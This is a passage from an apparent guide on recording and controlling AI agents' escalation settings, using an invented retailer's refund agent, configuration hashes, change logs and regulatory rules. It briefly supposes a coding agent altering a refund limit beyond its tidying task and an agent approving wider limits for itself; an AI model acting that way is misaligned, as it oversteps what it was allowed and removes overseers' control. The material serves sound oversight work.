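Its scores for existing agents are more worrying. They measure how well an investigator could reconstruct an incident, based on factors such as logging, log retention and control over prompt changes. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from a document collection averaged 21.0. The researchers devised the scoring system themselves, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But an organisation that adopts one of these agents shouldn't assume it will keep adequate records without extra work.

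*AgentRiskBOM* records a hash of the prompt, a kind of fingerprint, so that companies needn't reveal the wording. That makes sense for a document shared with outsiders. For its own baseline, an organisation should also keep the full text, because nobody can recover a prompt from its hash.

### One identifier for the whole set

Copying every setting into every decision record would be wasteful, so it is easier to give the whole set one identifier and record that. The usual method is to put the fields in a fixed order, write them as text in a fixed format and apply a hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always gives the same result, and even a one-character change gives a completely different one. For fields $f_1, \dots, f_k$,

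$$\text{identifier} = \text{SHA-256}\big(\text{fixed-format text of } f_1, \dots, f_k\big)$$

The fixed format matters because a hash depends on the exact characters, whatever they mean. "Limit 200, threshold 0.90" and "threshold 0.90, limit 200" describe the same settings but have different hashes. So do "0.9" and "0.90" if the system stores them as text. KYA avoids these false differences by following a published standard for writing structured data in exactly one way.

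The organisation needs to keep the approved settings as well as their identifier so that it can see what has changed. In Quadri's description, KYA recomputes the hash of the agent's current definition and compares it with the approved hash. If they match, it reports no drift. Otherwise, it uses the approved hash to look up the stored definition and lists the fields that have changed.

At the retailer, each decision record would hold the amount, the confidence score, the outcome and the identifier. With 10,000 cases a month, the identifiers would take up 640,000 characters a month, less than a megabyte. If the refund agent had worked this way, the identifier in its records would have changed on 12 May 2025, and anyone could have found the first case it handled under the £300 limit. They would still have needed the change log to find out who raised the limit and why.

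The running system has to compute the identifier from the values it is using. If it copies the identifier from the approval document and an engineer has mistyped the limit as £2,000, every record will carry the approved identifier, including the record of an unreviewed £1,500 refund. A wrong identifier is worse than none because it looks like proof that the agent was running on the authorised settings.

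The Australian government's guidance on version control for AI systems, *Statement 7*, similarly advises agencies to record a commit hash in their audit logs. This is the identifier that the version control software Git gives each saved version of a set of files. The hash is meant to identify the state of every element with one value, which keeps the logs smaller and simpler. The guidance also recommends giving all users a simple way to see which version of each component was in use when the system made a decision, citing appeals and court cases among the reasons people may need to know.

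The commit hash is a "should", so agencies can decide against it. They have less choice about version control in general, which is a "must". That requirement covers models, data and training settings, but exempts third-party software products subject to existing controls.

A commit hash covers only the files in the repository. The refund agent's limit is set in a vendor's console, so the team leader could change it without changing the hash. The retailer could automatically copy the console's settings into the repository whenever they change, or compute a separate hash from the live values. Hashing the live values is safer, because the copying can fail without anyone noticing.

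### Which settings belong in the hash

The hash should cover enough fields that important changes alter it, but not so many that it changes so often that staff stop paying attention to it. KYA is a good example of how hard it is to choose those fields.

KYA computes its hash over what Quadri calls 18 "policy-bearing" fields, although the paper lists 19. They include the prompt, the model, the tools, the access level and the mode of human involvement. KYA leaves out counters, timestamps and deployment details so that the hash stays the same while an unchanged agent runs.

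None of the 19 fields is a money limit or a confidence threshold, so the list is too short for the refund agent. If someone raised the agent's limit from £200 to £300 in the console, KYA's hash would stay the same unless the retailer had also written the limit into a listed field such as the prompt. The list is also too long. It includes the agent's name and description, so correcting a spelling mistake in the description would set off an alert.

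A better test is whether changing a field could alter which cases reach a person. The limit, the threshold, the prompt and the model version pass this test. The description passes only if the model reads it. If the retailer refunds customers in euros and converts the amounts to pounds, the exchange rate also passes, because it affects which refunds exceed £200. But including the rate would change the identifier every day, so the retailer should include the rule for choosing the rate and record the rate itself with each decision.

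Larger organisations may want two identifiers. A narrow one covers only the escalation settings, and any unexpected change to it should trigger an alert. A broad one, such as a commit hash, covers everything else that might help to reconstruct the system later, and needs checking only when a question comes up.

KYA's list is well chosen, but Quadri acknowledges that it misses some changes. The hash stays the same if the supplier alters the model behind the same name, if a tool starts to return different data, or if someone edits the documents that the agent consults. If the retailer's agent looks up the returns policy before it decides, a new sentence in that policy could affect its confidence in hundreds of cases.

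A setting can also stay the same while people stop following it. The KYA software partly addresses this problem by recording, for each run, the configured mode of human involvement and the mode the agent actually used. If an agent is configured for some human involvement but runs alone 90% of the time, KYA flags the difference.

The evidence for KYA is limited. The preprint comes from Veldt Labs, the company that develops the software. Its tests show that the versioning and drift functions run correctly on four database systems, but not how many real changes the hash would catch or miss in a working business.

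### Thresholds written in ordinary language

Suppose the refund agent's prompt contained the instruction "escalate if the customer is distressed". The retailer could use a hash to prove that nobody had altered these words, but not to find out what the model counts as distress.

Given the same escalation instruction, one model might escalate any message with an angry word in it, while another might wait until the customer mentions crying. So the baseline needs the exact text of the instruction, the model version and some evidence of how that model applied it.

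A fixed set of borderline cases can provide this evidence. The retailer might write 40 customer messages that could reasonably be classified either way. Good examples are "Three weeks. This is a joke" and "I bought this for my dad but he passed away, so I don't need it now", which is calm in tone but clearly sad. Obvious cases are less useful because nearly any model will get them right, but a few are worth including to check that the test works.

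Before the test, whoever approves the rule should mark the messages they would want a person to see. These marks show what the approver meant by "distressed", which is as close as a written rule can come to having an authorised threshold. The model's answers show the deployed threshold. If the approver marked the message about the father but the model didn't escalate it, the retailer should rewrite the instruction before launch.

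The model may answer differently each time, so the retailer should run each message more than once and record how often the model escalates it. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. If the model never escalates a message in 10 runs, its true escalation rate for that message could still be about 26%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no escalations ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). With 30 runs and no escalations, that figure is about 10%.

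The retailer has to do this at go-live because it may not be able to later. Suppliers of hosted models retire old versions, and after that a customer can't run them to see how they would have treated a complaint from March 2025. An organisation that runs an openly published model on its own computers can keep a copy, but it also needs to keep the software and settings it used to run the model. Even then, saving the results at go-live is much easier than recreating them two years later.

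The retailer could rerun the same 40 messages every week and compare the results with those from go-live, because KYA's hash can't detect when a supplier changes the model behind the same name. A clear shift in the results with no change in the identifier would suggest that the model has changed. Unchanged results wouldn't prove that the model is the same, because a changed model could treat these 40 messages as before and others differently. Staff should also keep the test messages out of the prompt, since a model that has seen them as examples may handle them better than it handles real customers' messages.

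### Who signs the baseline

Signing a baseline confirms that the list is complete and matches the live system, and that the organisation accepts these limits. An engineer can check the first claim, but only someone with authority over the money or the customers can make the second. At the retailer, an engineer might sign for the first and the head of customer service for the second. If the engineer signs for both, the retailer can prove what it deployed, but not that it authorised those limits.

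KYA lets an organisation put a digital signature on the hash of an approved definition, so an auditor can later verify exactly which version somebody approved. The signature doesn't show that the person understood what they were signing, so the head of customer service should also have a page in plain English with the limits, the written rules and the results of the borderline cases.

In the Australian guidance, version control includes recording approvals from "accountable officials" for workflow and model reviews, training data and relevant training settings. UK financial firms must also put someone in charge. Their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the firm and its senior managers remain responsible for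 compliance even when a supplier built the system, and must show that they understand how much autonomy it has and what controls it needs. A manager who has signed a full list of escalation settings can show this much more easily than one who has seen only the supplier's marketing material.

A month earlier the FCA had published *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision of firms. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which led to gaps in their documentation.

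The paper creates no new rules. Its examples are illustrative, so they don't show how common these failures are, but they do support doing the inventory before launch. If the retailer waited until after 12 May 2025, its staff would read £300 from the console and might well approve it as the baseline without learning that the limit had been £200.

An organisation with several agents also needs a central register that lists each agent, its owner and the identifier of its current baseline. Without one, the retailer could inventory its refund agent carefully and still miss an agent that another team bought last month. A sensible guide to what the register should include is the scope of the FCA's paper, which Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes as covering tools that a firm builds itself, buys from a supplier,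 receives as part of another system or gives to staff to support their decisions. Tools inside other systems are the easiest to miss. For example, a routine update to the retailer's payment software could add an AI feature that approves small refunds, with a threshold that nobody at the retailer chose.

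## What each entry in the change log must contain

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade automatically to keep records of any material change to their trading software. Under Article 5(7), these records must allow the firm to determine when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it was.

The team leader's change on 12 May 2025 to the refund agent's limit would have failed on all four points. But Article 5(7) is too short to serve as a template. It applies to changes in "software", so a firm might argue that typing a new number into a settings screen doesn't count. "When" could mean the time someone approved the change, put it into effect or wrote it down. The article also doesn't mention the reason for the change.

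The Financial Conduct Authority's 2018 review, *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets*, found that trading firms had difficulty showing what amounted to a "material" change. An organisation can avoid this problem by logging every change to an escalation threshold. When a model's confidence scores are coarse, even a tiny change to the threshold can release a large block of cases, so nobody can safely judge in advance which changes are too small to matter.

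### What other rules add

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, requires a firm to keep details of the trading parameters or limits that apply to its system (PRA Rulebook, *Algorithmic Trading*, rule 2.3, January 2018 version). The rule doesn't mention changes to them, so a firm also needs something like Article 5(7) to show which limit applied when.

The New York Department of Financial Services' *Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*, known as Part 504, covers software that monitors transactions for money laundering, the kind of monitoring that U.S. Bank capped. The rule followed investigations that found a lack of "robust governance, oversight, and accountability at senior levels". It requires institutions to document their current detection scenarios and the underlying assumptions, parameters and thresholds, and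 to have procedures to ensure that changes are "defined, managed, controlled, reported, and audited".

Because the first requirement covers only what is "current", a bank could meet it by documenting today's thresholds accurately and overwriting the document at every change. The history therefore depends on the second requirement. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance* (2016) notes that both requirements apply only to the extent that they are relevant to the institution.

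The clearest rule against overwriting is the US Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR 11.10(e), in the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*. It requires companies that keep certain electronic records to have a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the date and time of each entry, change and deletion. A change must not obscure what the record held before. Buta, who writes about quality systems for the pharmaceutical industry, complains that many teams reduce this to logging "who changed what, with a timestamp". He thinks the most important words are "secure" and "shall not obscure previously recorded information".

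In 2003 guidance on the scope of these rules, the FDA said it did not intend to enforce some of them, including the one on audit trails, while it re-examined them. Companies still had to follow other rules on dates, the order of events and keeping earlier entries visible, according to the guidance as quoted in The FDA Group's *Audit Trail Requirements in Electronic GxP Systems*. One of these is 21 CFR 58.130, which covers laboratory studies. FDAnews' *Audit Trails Remain Critical Defense During FDA Inspection* quotes the regulation's requirement that a change to automated data leave the original entry visible, give a reason and a date, and identify the person responsible.

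Together, these rules cover most of what a good entry needs, although none was written for a retailer's refund agent. Article 5(7) requires an approver and 58.130 requires a reason, but neither requires both. None of the rules requires an expiry date or separate fields for the effective time and the recorded time.

### A complete entry

In the invented example, someone at the retailer notices on Tuesday 10 June 2025 that the console shows £300 while the launch approval gives £200. She restores the £200 limit. The head of customer service still wants £300, so the retailer makes the change again, this time through the proper process. The new limit takes effect on Saturday 14 June at 10:00 UTC (11:00 British Summer Time).

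The table shows the full entry, with invented names, and the question that nobody could answer if a field were missing.

| Field | Entry for 14 June 2025 (invented) | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and scope | Refund agent, largest refund paid without review; all UK orders, in pounds | Which cases did the change affect? |
| Old value | At most £200 | What could the agent do just before the change? |
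| New value | At most £300 | What could it do afterwards? |
| Effective time | 14 June 2025, 10:00 UTC | Which limit applied to a refund paid that morning? |
| Approval time | 12 June 2025, 15:20 UTC | Did the agent ever run on a limit that nobody had approved? |
| Recorded time | 14 June 2025, 10:02 UTC | What would someone who checked the log at 10:01 have believed? |
| Author | Dana Reid, team leader, own login | Who made the change and can explain it? |
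| Approver and source of authority | Helen Marsh, head of customer service; refund policy, version 4, lets her approve limits up to £500 | Did the approver have the right to agree to this? |
| Reason | Refunds between £200 and £300 waited four days for review on average in April | Why did the retailer want the change, and does that reason still hold? |
| Evidence consulted | 200 reviewed refund requests of £200.01 to £300, from 3 March to 9 May; staff paid 194 | What did the approver know about the risk? |
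| Expiry date | None; review due 14 December 2025 | Did the approver mean the change to last? |
| Identifiers before and after | 9f2c41d7 and b80e6a35 (first eight characters) | Did anything else change at the same time? |

Twelve fields may seem like a lot for one number. The Financial Conduct Authority rightly warns against making the process for amending risk controls so burdensome that firms set them at inappropriately high levels that are difficult to change. At the retailer, a team leader who dreads the form might ask for £1,000 so that she never has to fill it in again.

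Software can fill in most of each entry. It can record the old value, the login and the time, and compute both identifiers. It can also take the approval from the approver's own login and look up her authority in a list. The team leader chooses the setting and then types only the new value, the reason, the evidence and the expiry date.

### Values and scope

Each entry should record the old value, even though the previous entry should already contain it, because that entry could be wrong or missing. If one entry sets the limit to £200 and the next gives £300 as the old value, somebody changed the limit in between without logging it. The software should therefore read the old value from the live system, not copy it from the log.

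The entry also needs the exact comparison, "at most £300", not just the number. For a prompt, it must contain the full old and new texts. A summary such as "shortened for a friendlier tone" would not show that the instruction about gifts had gone.

The scope shows which cases the setting governs. It is hard, for example, to tell which of Meta's October 2023 threshold changes applied to a particular post, because the public accounts describe different regions. If the retailer had raised the limit only for customers with five years of purchases, an entry reading "£200 to £300" would be true but would mislead readers about what the agent could do for everyone else.

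The identifiers let an auditor find changes that the entry's author forgot to mention. The retailer had restored the original settings on 10 June, so the identifier before the June change should match that of the 3 March baseline. If it doesn't, the restoration missed something. The later identifier should appear in the decision log from 10:00 on 14 June. An auditor can also compare the two stored sets of settings to confirm that only the limit changed, and that nobody lowered the confidence threshold in the same update.

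### Reason, evidence and expiry

Recording the reason for a change lets a later manager judge whether the change still makes sense. If the wait for a review falls from four days to four hours, the retailer's reason for the £300 limit mostly no longer applies. Without a record of that reason, nobody would know that the shorter wait was relevant to the limit.

Pharmaceutical regulators are moving towards making the reason for a change a compulsory field. ProPharma's *Annex 11 2011 Version vs. Annex 11 2025 Draft Version* compares the EU's 2011 guidelines on computer systems in medicine manufacturing with the 2025 draft. The 2011 version says people should document the reason for a change. Under the draft, the system must prompt for the reason and store it.

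Prompting people for a reason doesn't ensure that they give the true one, as the false reason in U.S. Bank's minutes shows. The evidence field lets an auditor check the reason. A reader with a link to the bank's own analysis could quickly have found that it contradicted the minutes.

Recording the reason for a change also lets people object if it is unacceptable. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2017) quotes a ban on banks changing their monitoring because they couldn't review all the alerts. The ban appears to come from the proposed version of Part 504 and is not in the adopted text. A bank that raises a threshold because it lacks staff therefore doesn't automatically break Part 504, but its board and examiners would want to know.

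A reader can use the retailer's evidence in this field to estimate whether the change saves money. Staff refused 6 of the 200 requests, or 3%. If they were right to refuse them and the average request was for £250, automatic payment would cost about $0.03 \times 250 = £7.50$ per request in wrong refunds. The change saves money if a review costs more than that. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%, which would put the cost between £2.50 and £15. The head of customer service could still reasonably approve the change, but the entry shows how uncertain the figures were when she did.

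The sample stops on 9 May because the agent itself paid most refunds in this range from 12 May to 10 June, without staff deciding whether those customers deserved the money. Counting these refunds as successes would have made the evidence look better than it was.

An expiry date is most useful for temporary changes. If the team leader had logged the lower confidence threshold for the November sale with an end date of 1 December, the authorised setting would have returned to 0.90 that day, and anyone could have seen that the live system was still at 0.80. The entry should also give the value that applies afterwards, because "until 1 December" doesn't show whether that is 0.90 or something else. For a permanent change, the author should write "none" as the expiry date, since an empty box might mean that someone forgot to fill it in.

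### Effective time and recorded time

The effective time is when a setting began to apply, and the recorded time is when someone, or the software, wrote the entry. They can be minutes or months apart, so a log needs both to show which setting applied at a given time and which one people believed applied.

The software developer Martin Fowler gives a payroll example in *Temporal Patterns* (2005). An employee earns $100 a day, and the company pays him at this rate on 25 February. On 15 March the company learns that his rate had risen to $211 on 15 February. On 4 April it learns that the new rate should have been $255, not $211.

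Someone who asks on 1 March what his rate was on 25 February gets $100. The same question gets $211 on 20 March and $255 on 5 April. The last answer is correct, but only the first explains the payment the company made on 25 February. If every entry includes both times, the company can recover all three answers.

*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) calls the effective time "valid time" and the recorded time "transaction time". The user normally supplies the valid time, so it can be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. The system generates the transaction time, which can't be in the future and which nobody can change afterwards. Likewise, whoever writes a change log entry may give an effective time in the past or the future, but should never be able to type the recorded time.

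Someone later adds the missing entry for the retailer's increase in the limit from £200 to £300, with an effective date of 12 May and a recorded date of 10 June. For the 29 days between those dates, anyone who relied on the log would have believed that the limit was still £200. A manager who told a customer in late May that the agent couldn't pay more than £200 was wrong, but she had read the log correctly. If the entry held only the effective date, she would appear not to have checked the log.

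The entry should be only as precise as the retailer's evidence. The console didn't record the time of the change, so the effective time should read "12 May, exact time unknown". The approval was a phone call on 9 May, and the entry should give that date and note that nobody wrote it down until 10 June. A made-up time of 09:00 would be worse than marking the time unknown, because a later reader might use it to decide whether a particular refund was allowed.

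The approval time is a third fact. Writing $t_a$, $t_e$ and $t_r$ for the approval, effective and recorded times, the two delays that matter are

$$\text{time without approval} = \max(0,\ t_a - t_e), \qquad \text{time missing from the log} = \max(0,\ t_r - t_e)$$

For the change of 14 June, the first is zero and the second is two minutes. If the head of customer service had instead approved it at 15:00, the agent would have run for five hours on a limit that nobody had authorised. Such retroactive approval may be a sensible response to an emergency, but in a log without approval times it looks the same as approval in advance.

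Where possible, the effective time should come from the running system, because some software rereads its settings only every few minutes. An employee might save a higher refund limit at 10:00 while the agent keeps using the old one until 10:04. If the entry gave 10:00 as the effective time, a £250 refund sent to a reviewer at 10:02 under the old limit would look like a fault.

O'Reilly's *Temporal Requirements*, a book chapter on databases, argues that only data with both times can satisfy a business's request to keep history. Fowler, however, thinks it is often better to store a detailed trace of each calculation than to build a database that handles both times throughout.

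For an AI system, the decision log is that trace, but it doesn't show when people learned of a change. Fowler also recommends putting both dates in every audit log entry, because it is simple and keeps the log useful for both kinds of question. Searching by both dates takes more thought (see "Reconstructing what was authorised at a given moment"), but an organisation can learn to do that later, whereas it can't recover a date that nobody stored.

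### Why a correction is a new entry

People will make mistakes in the log. Correcting a mistake by editing the original entry destroys evidence, even when the correction is right.

Suppose the team leader had entered 11:00 UTC for the June change because the office clock showed 11:00. The agent pays a £280 refund at 10:20 UTC. On 17 June an auditor checks the payment against the log, which gives the limit at that time as £200, and reports a breach. The next day the team leader realises her mistake.

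If she edits the entry to 10:00, the log will be accurate, but the auditor's report will look careless. Adding a correction instead would show readers that the payment was within the limit and that the auditor had good reason to think otherwise on 17 June.

*When Did It Happen?* (Beck) makes the same point with the example of a customer's address. The customer moves on Tuesday, the company uses the wrong address on Wednesday, and it learns of the move on Thursday. If it then inserts the right address into the history, it can no longer tell which one it used on Wednesday. *The Audit Trail Advantage* (Brandt, 2014) quotes FDA guidance that calls for audit trails to grow in chronological order and never let new information overwrite existing data.

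A correction should point to the entry it corrects, give the wrong and right values of the field, and have its own author, reason and recorded time. It doesn't change the live system, so the identifiers stay the same. Restoring the limit to £200 on 10 June did change the live system, so it needs a full entry of its own.

Corrections need approval when they alter what someone authorised. Otherwise a person could log a rise in the threshold to £300, get it approved, and later "correct" the new value to £3,000.

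Fowler sees no legitimate need to alter the recorded time afterwards, "unless fraud is one of your requirements". If an entry is wrong about when a change took effect, a new entry can correct the effective time without altering the recorded time of the old one. Preventing someone from quietly rewriting the log is a separate technical problem.

### Who made the change

The author field often contains an account name, which may not identify a person. If five people at the retailer share a login called "admin", the log can show at most that one of them made the change. Shift rotas might help, but not if two of the five were working at 10:00.

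Pharmaceutical rules are fairly strict about who may change a record and how that person is identified. The eCFR requires companies to limit access to authorised individuals, check each person's authority before they alter a record, and hold individuals accountable for actions initiated under their electronic signatures. *Comparison of FDA and EU Regulations for Audit Trails* (McDowall, 2014) quotes the EU counterpart, which calls for systems designed to record the identity of anyone who enters, changes, confirms or deletes data. The word "confirms" is useful because approvers need personal logins as much as authors do.

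Even a personal account doesn't reliably show who made a change if other people can use it. GMP Compliance's *Annex 11 Draft* reports that the 2025 draft of the EU guidelines treats smart card access as inadequate if another person could use the card. The draft also requires companies to separate administrators' rights from ordinary users' rights. At the retailer, the team leader whose changes are logged shouldn't be able to delete log entries.

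Each entry should name the person who requested the change as well as the account that made it. Many organisations use a service account, which is a login for a program, to copy approved settings to the live system. The log may then accurately show that "deploy-bot" made every change for two years, without showing who requested any of them.

Each entry must record the approver's name and the source of her authority. Under the European Commission's regulation, a person designated by senior management must authorise a substantial update to a trading algorithm, so a firm needs evidence of the designation as well as the signature. The refund entry cites version 4 of the refund policy because a later version might lower the head of customer service's own limit to £250. An auditor who looked only at the later version would wrongly conclude that she had exceeded her authority. Mondaq's *New York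 State Department Of Financial Services Issues New Guidance* reports that in September 2026 the state's financial regulator listed similar weaknesses, unassigned ownership and undocumented risk decisions, among the recurring problems in firms' cybersecurity assessments.

AI agents make attribution harder because they can propose a change, make it, or do both. The entry should name the agent, its version, and a person who is answerable for what it did. The person is needed because a company can't discipline an agent or call it as a witness, and the supplier may have retired the model by the time anyone asks about the change.

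How to fill in the fields depends on whether the agent only suggested the change or also made it. Suppose the retailer has a second agent that studies the review queue and suggests raising the limit to £300. If the team leader reads the suggestion and changes the limit herself, she is the author, and the evidence field should mention the agent's suggestion. If the agent changes the limit after the head of customer service approves the increase, the agent is the author, and the entry also names the employee who runs the agent. The head of customer service is the approver in both cases.

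An agent might also adjust a setting without asking each time. The Financial Conduct Authority describes as good practice a similar arrangement for people, in which certain front-line staff may adjust specific controls within levels agreed in advance with the risk function. The retailer could let the second agent move the refund limit between £150 and £250. The authorised setting is then that range, and the approver is whoever agreed to it. Every adjustment still needs its own entry, because the range alone doesn't show whether the agent could pay a £220 refund at noon on a particular day.

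The opposite mistake happens when an agent uses a person's login. An engineer might ask a coding agent on her laptop to tidy a settings file, and the agent might change the refund limit in the process. The log then shows her name, though she may not know that the limit changed. She is still answerable for the change, but an investigator who doesn't know about the agent will ask her the wrong questions. Giving the agent its own account, linked to hers, avoids this.

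An agent should never be the approver, because if it approves wider limits for itself, no person has agreed to them. Agents can also write a fluent reason for almost any change, so the approver should check the evidence as well as the explanation.

### The same change, badly recorded

Real change logs contain many entries like this one:

> 14 June 2025, 10:02 UTC. admin: limits updated per ops

Suppose the retailer discovers in March 2026 that a £280 refund the agent paid on 14 June at 10:01 UTC went to a fraudster. Its insurer asks whether the agent had permission to pay that amount without review.

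With the full entry, the retailer can answer in a minute. The limit was £300 from 10:00, and the head of customer service had approved it two days earlier under a policy that allowed her to. If the insurer thinks the limit was too high, it can raise that with the person who chose it.

The retailer can't tell from the short entry which limits changed. The refund agent has a money limit, a confidence threshold and a limit on failed attempts, and "limits" could mean any of them. The entry also doesn't show when the change took effect, because 10:02 is only when someone wrote the line. The change might have taken effect at 10:00 or at 10:02, and the payment, made at 10:01, was within the limit only in the first case.

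The words "per ops" are just as unclear, because the operations team may have requested the change, approved it or only heard about it. The "admin" login doesn't identify the person who could explain. The entry also omits why the retailer wanted the change and how long it was meant to last.

The decision log helps a little. It shows that the agent paid £280 without review at 10:01, so the deployed limit was probably at least £280 by then. But the insurer already knew about the payment and wanted to know whether anyone had authorised the agent to make it.

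## Routing every change through the log and finding those that bypassed it

A well-designed log entry does not help if the team leader can raise the refund limit without writing one, as she did on 12 May 2025. An organisation can prevent this by making the live system take its settings only from an approved and recorded version. Few organisations manage this for every setting, so most also need to compare the live values with the approved ones to find changes that bypassed the log.

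### A change that starts in a file

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends keeping escalation thresholds in a versioned store, where each version has a number, a description of the change, an author and a link to its test results. The simplest such store is a text file under version control.

Suppose the retailer had kept the refund agent's settings in a file like this when it raised the limit in June 2025. The team leader would have changed 200 to 300 in a copy of the file and submitted the edit as a proposal with her reason. At that point, the agent would still have been using the old limit.

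Software runs April's refund requests through the old and new rules and lists those that take a different route. Someone who typed 3000 by mistake as the new threshold would probably notice, because the list would include refunds of £2,500.

The retailer learns more from this test when a limit goes up than when it comes down. Staff reviewed the requests between £200 and £300 in April, so the retailer knows which ones they refused. If it later wants to go back to £200, the agent will have paid the affected requests by itself, and nobody will know how many of those payments were wrong.

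A second person then approves the proposal. The US tax agency's *2.125.1 Change Management Policy* (IRS, 2026) goes further by requiring separate people or roles to propose, assess, authorise, carry out and check a change, so that nobody controls it from start to finish. A small retailer can't find five people for every edit, but it can usually find a second person to approve it.

After the approval, a program copies the new value to the live system and records when the agent started using it. AWS suggests giving a new version only 5–10% of cases at first. This reduces the damage from a bad change, but it also means that two limits are in force at once. If the refund agent handles 10,000 cases a month, or about 333 a day, a 10% rollout would apply the £300 limit to roughly 33 cases a day and the £200 limit to the rest. Only the configuration identifier in each decision record would show which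 limit applied to a particular refund.

AWS also wants teams to be able to undo a bad change in under five minutes, and to practise doing so every quarter. The rollback should restore a version the team has marked as known good, because the previous version might be only an hour old. But a rollback can also change a threshold. If the retailer never marked the June settings as good, a rollback in July to fix a faulty prompt would also return the limit to £200, though nobody had decided to lower it. The software should therefore write a full log entry for every rollback.

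The last step is to remove direct write access to the live settings from every account except the deployment program's. Otherwise people can still bypass the process. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng, 2026) makes the same point about software that checks agents' actions against policy. The software's guarantee holds only if every change goes through the checked route, which direct database writes and administrators' scripts bypass.

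### When the setting lives in a vendor's console

Many organisations can't put the setting in a file because it exists only in a supplier's console. The better consoles can export an audit log, which usually records who changed a value and when.

An audit log of this kind records changes after they happen, so it doesn't stop anyone from making a change that nobody has tested or approved. It also normally has no entry for the approver or the reason. If the team leader changes the limit at 10:00, the log can show her login, the time and perhaps the old and new limits, but the retailer still has to find out whether the head of customer service agreed.

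If the console lets other programs change its settings, the retailer can keep the approved values in its own file and have the deployment program write them to the console. The retailer should then remove the staff's editing rights. If the console doesn't allow this, the retailer can restrict editing to two people, require an approved request before each edit, and match every event in the exported log to a request. Any event without a request is an unrecorded change. Approved requests with no matching event are also worth investigating, because the approved value may never have reached the agent.

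The refund agent's console in the example keeps only current values, so it has no past values to export. The retailer would have to read the values at regular intervals and save them itself.

### How much approval a change needs

AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers. Minor wording changes to a prompt need only automated tests. New tool connections, changes to a prompt's structure and adjustments to model parameters also need a colleague's review. Increases in autonomy, model changes and changes to guardrails need approval from both a technical lead and a business owner. The tests always run first, so nobody spends time reviewing a proposal that fails them.

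Raising the refund limit belongs in the top tier, since it lets the agent do more by itself. Lowering it is harder to place because it changes a guardrail but gives people more control. One colleague's approval seems enough to me for most reductions, provided the review team knows about them. When refunds already wait four days for a reviewer, a lower limit could make the queue much longer.

The bottom tier is risky for written thresholds, because deleting the instruction about gifts could pass for a minor wording change.

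Basing the tier on the test results would be better. If the new prompt sends every past and borderline case the same way as the old one, automated approval is reasonable. If some cases that used to reach a person no longer do, the business owner should see those cases before she approves the change. The software should run each case several times, as in the test at go-live.

Approvers are also sometimes away, so AWS suggests that low-risk changes could go through automatically after a timeout, while riskier ones pass to a backup approver. Automatic approval is fine for a logging setting, but a looser escalation threshold should always go to the backup, because otherwise the retailer would have an authorised limit that no person had agreed to.

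### Ranges agreed in advance

An organisation can approve a range instead of approving each small adjustment separately. The IRS uses the term "standard change" for a pre-authorised, low-risk change that follows an approved pattern.

This idea is most developed in medical device regulation. A manufacturer that wants to keep improving an AI-enabled device can give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025)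 that the guidance also explains when a change still requires a new submission.

The same three parts work for a refund agent. Suppose the head of customer service allows the team leader to set the limit anywhere from £250 to £350 and the confidence threshold anywhere from 0.88 to 0.95. The plan would require a replay of last month's cases before each adjustment and include an estimate of the cost of wrong refunds.

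That estimate has to cover the loosest combination, £350 with a threshold of 0.88. Someone might have tested £350 at 0.90 and £300 at 0.88 and found both acceptable, but the team leader could move both settings to their limits on the same day. The plan should also cap the number of extra cases that any single adjustment releases, because if the scores are coarse, a small change to the threshold could release many cases at once.

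The range should stay where the approver set it. If the retailer centres each new range on the current value, a team leader who always chooses the top can go from £350 to £400 and then £450 without leaving an approved range. The plan also needs an end date, so that someone has to compare the current range with the original baseline.

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, which need a conformity assessment before they go on the market. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that the change must also affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment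 after such a modification, and CERRE notes that a customer who makes one can become the system's provider, with all of a provider's duties.

It isn't clear when moving a threshold counts as a substantial modification under the EU's AI Act. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer screens job applicants with a high-risk system, and its HR department lowers the shortlist cut-off through the vendor's configuration screen. The code and training data stay the same, but the system's risk profile may change. CERRE also lists safety thresholds and human oversight arrangements among the changes that might affect compliance, but it leaves the answer to guidelines that the EU's AI Office was still preparing in June 2026. Recital 128 of the Act gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples, which don't help much with a changed number.

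A provider can reduce the doubt by including a range of thresholds in the original assessment, because it will then have foreseen any change within that range. Article 43(4) explicitly exempts changes determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. A provider whose customers adjust a threshold by hand would do better to rely on the words "not foreseen or planned" in Article 3(23). The customer's change log can then show whether the threshold ever left the assessed range.

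From 2 December 2027, these duties apply to systems in listed areas such as employment and access to essential services, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. A refund agent probably falls outside those areas, but its owner could still usefully ask whether the people who approved the system foresaw a change.

### Urgent changes

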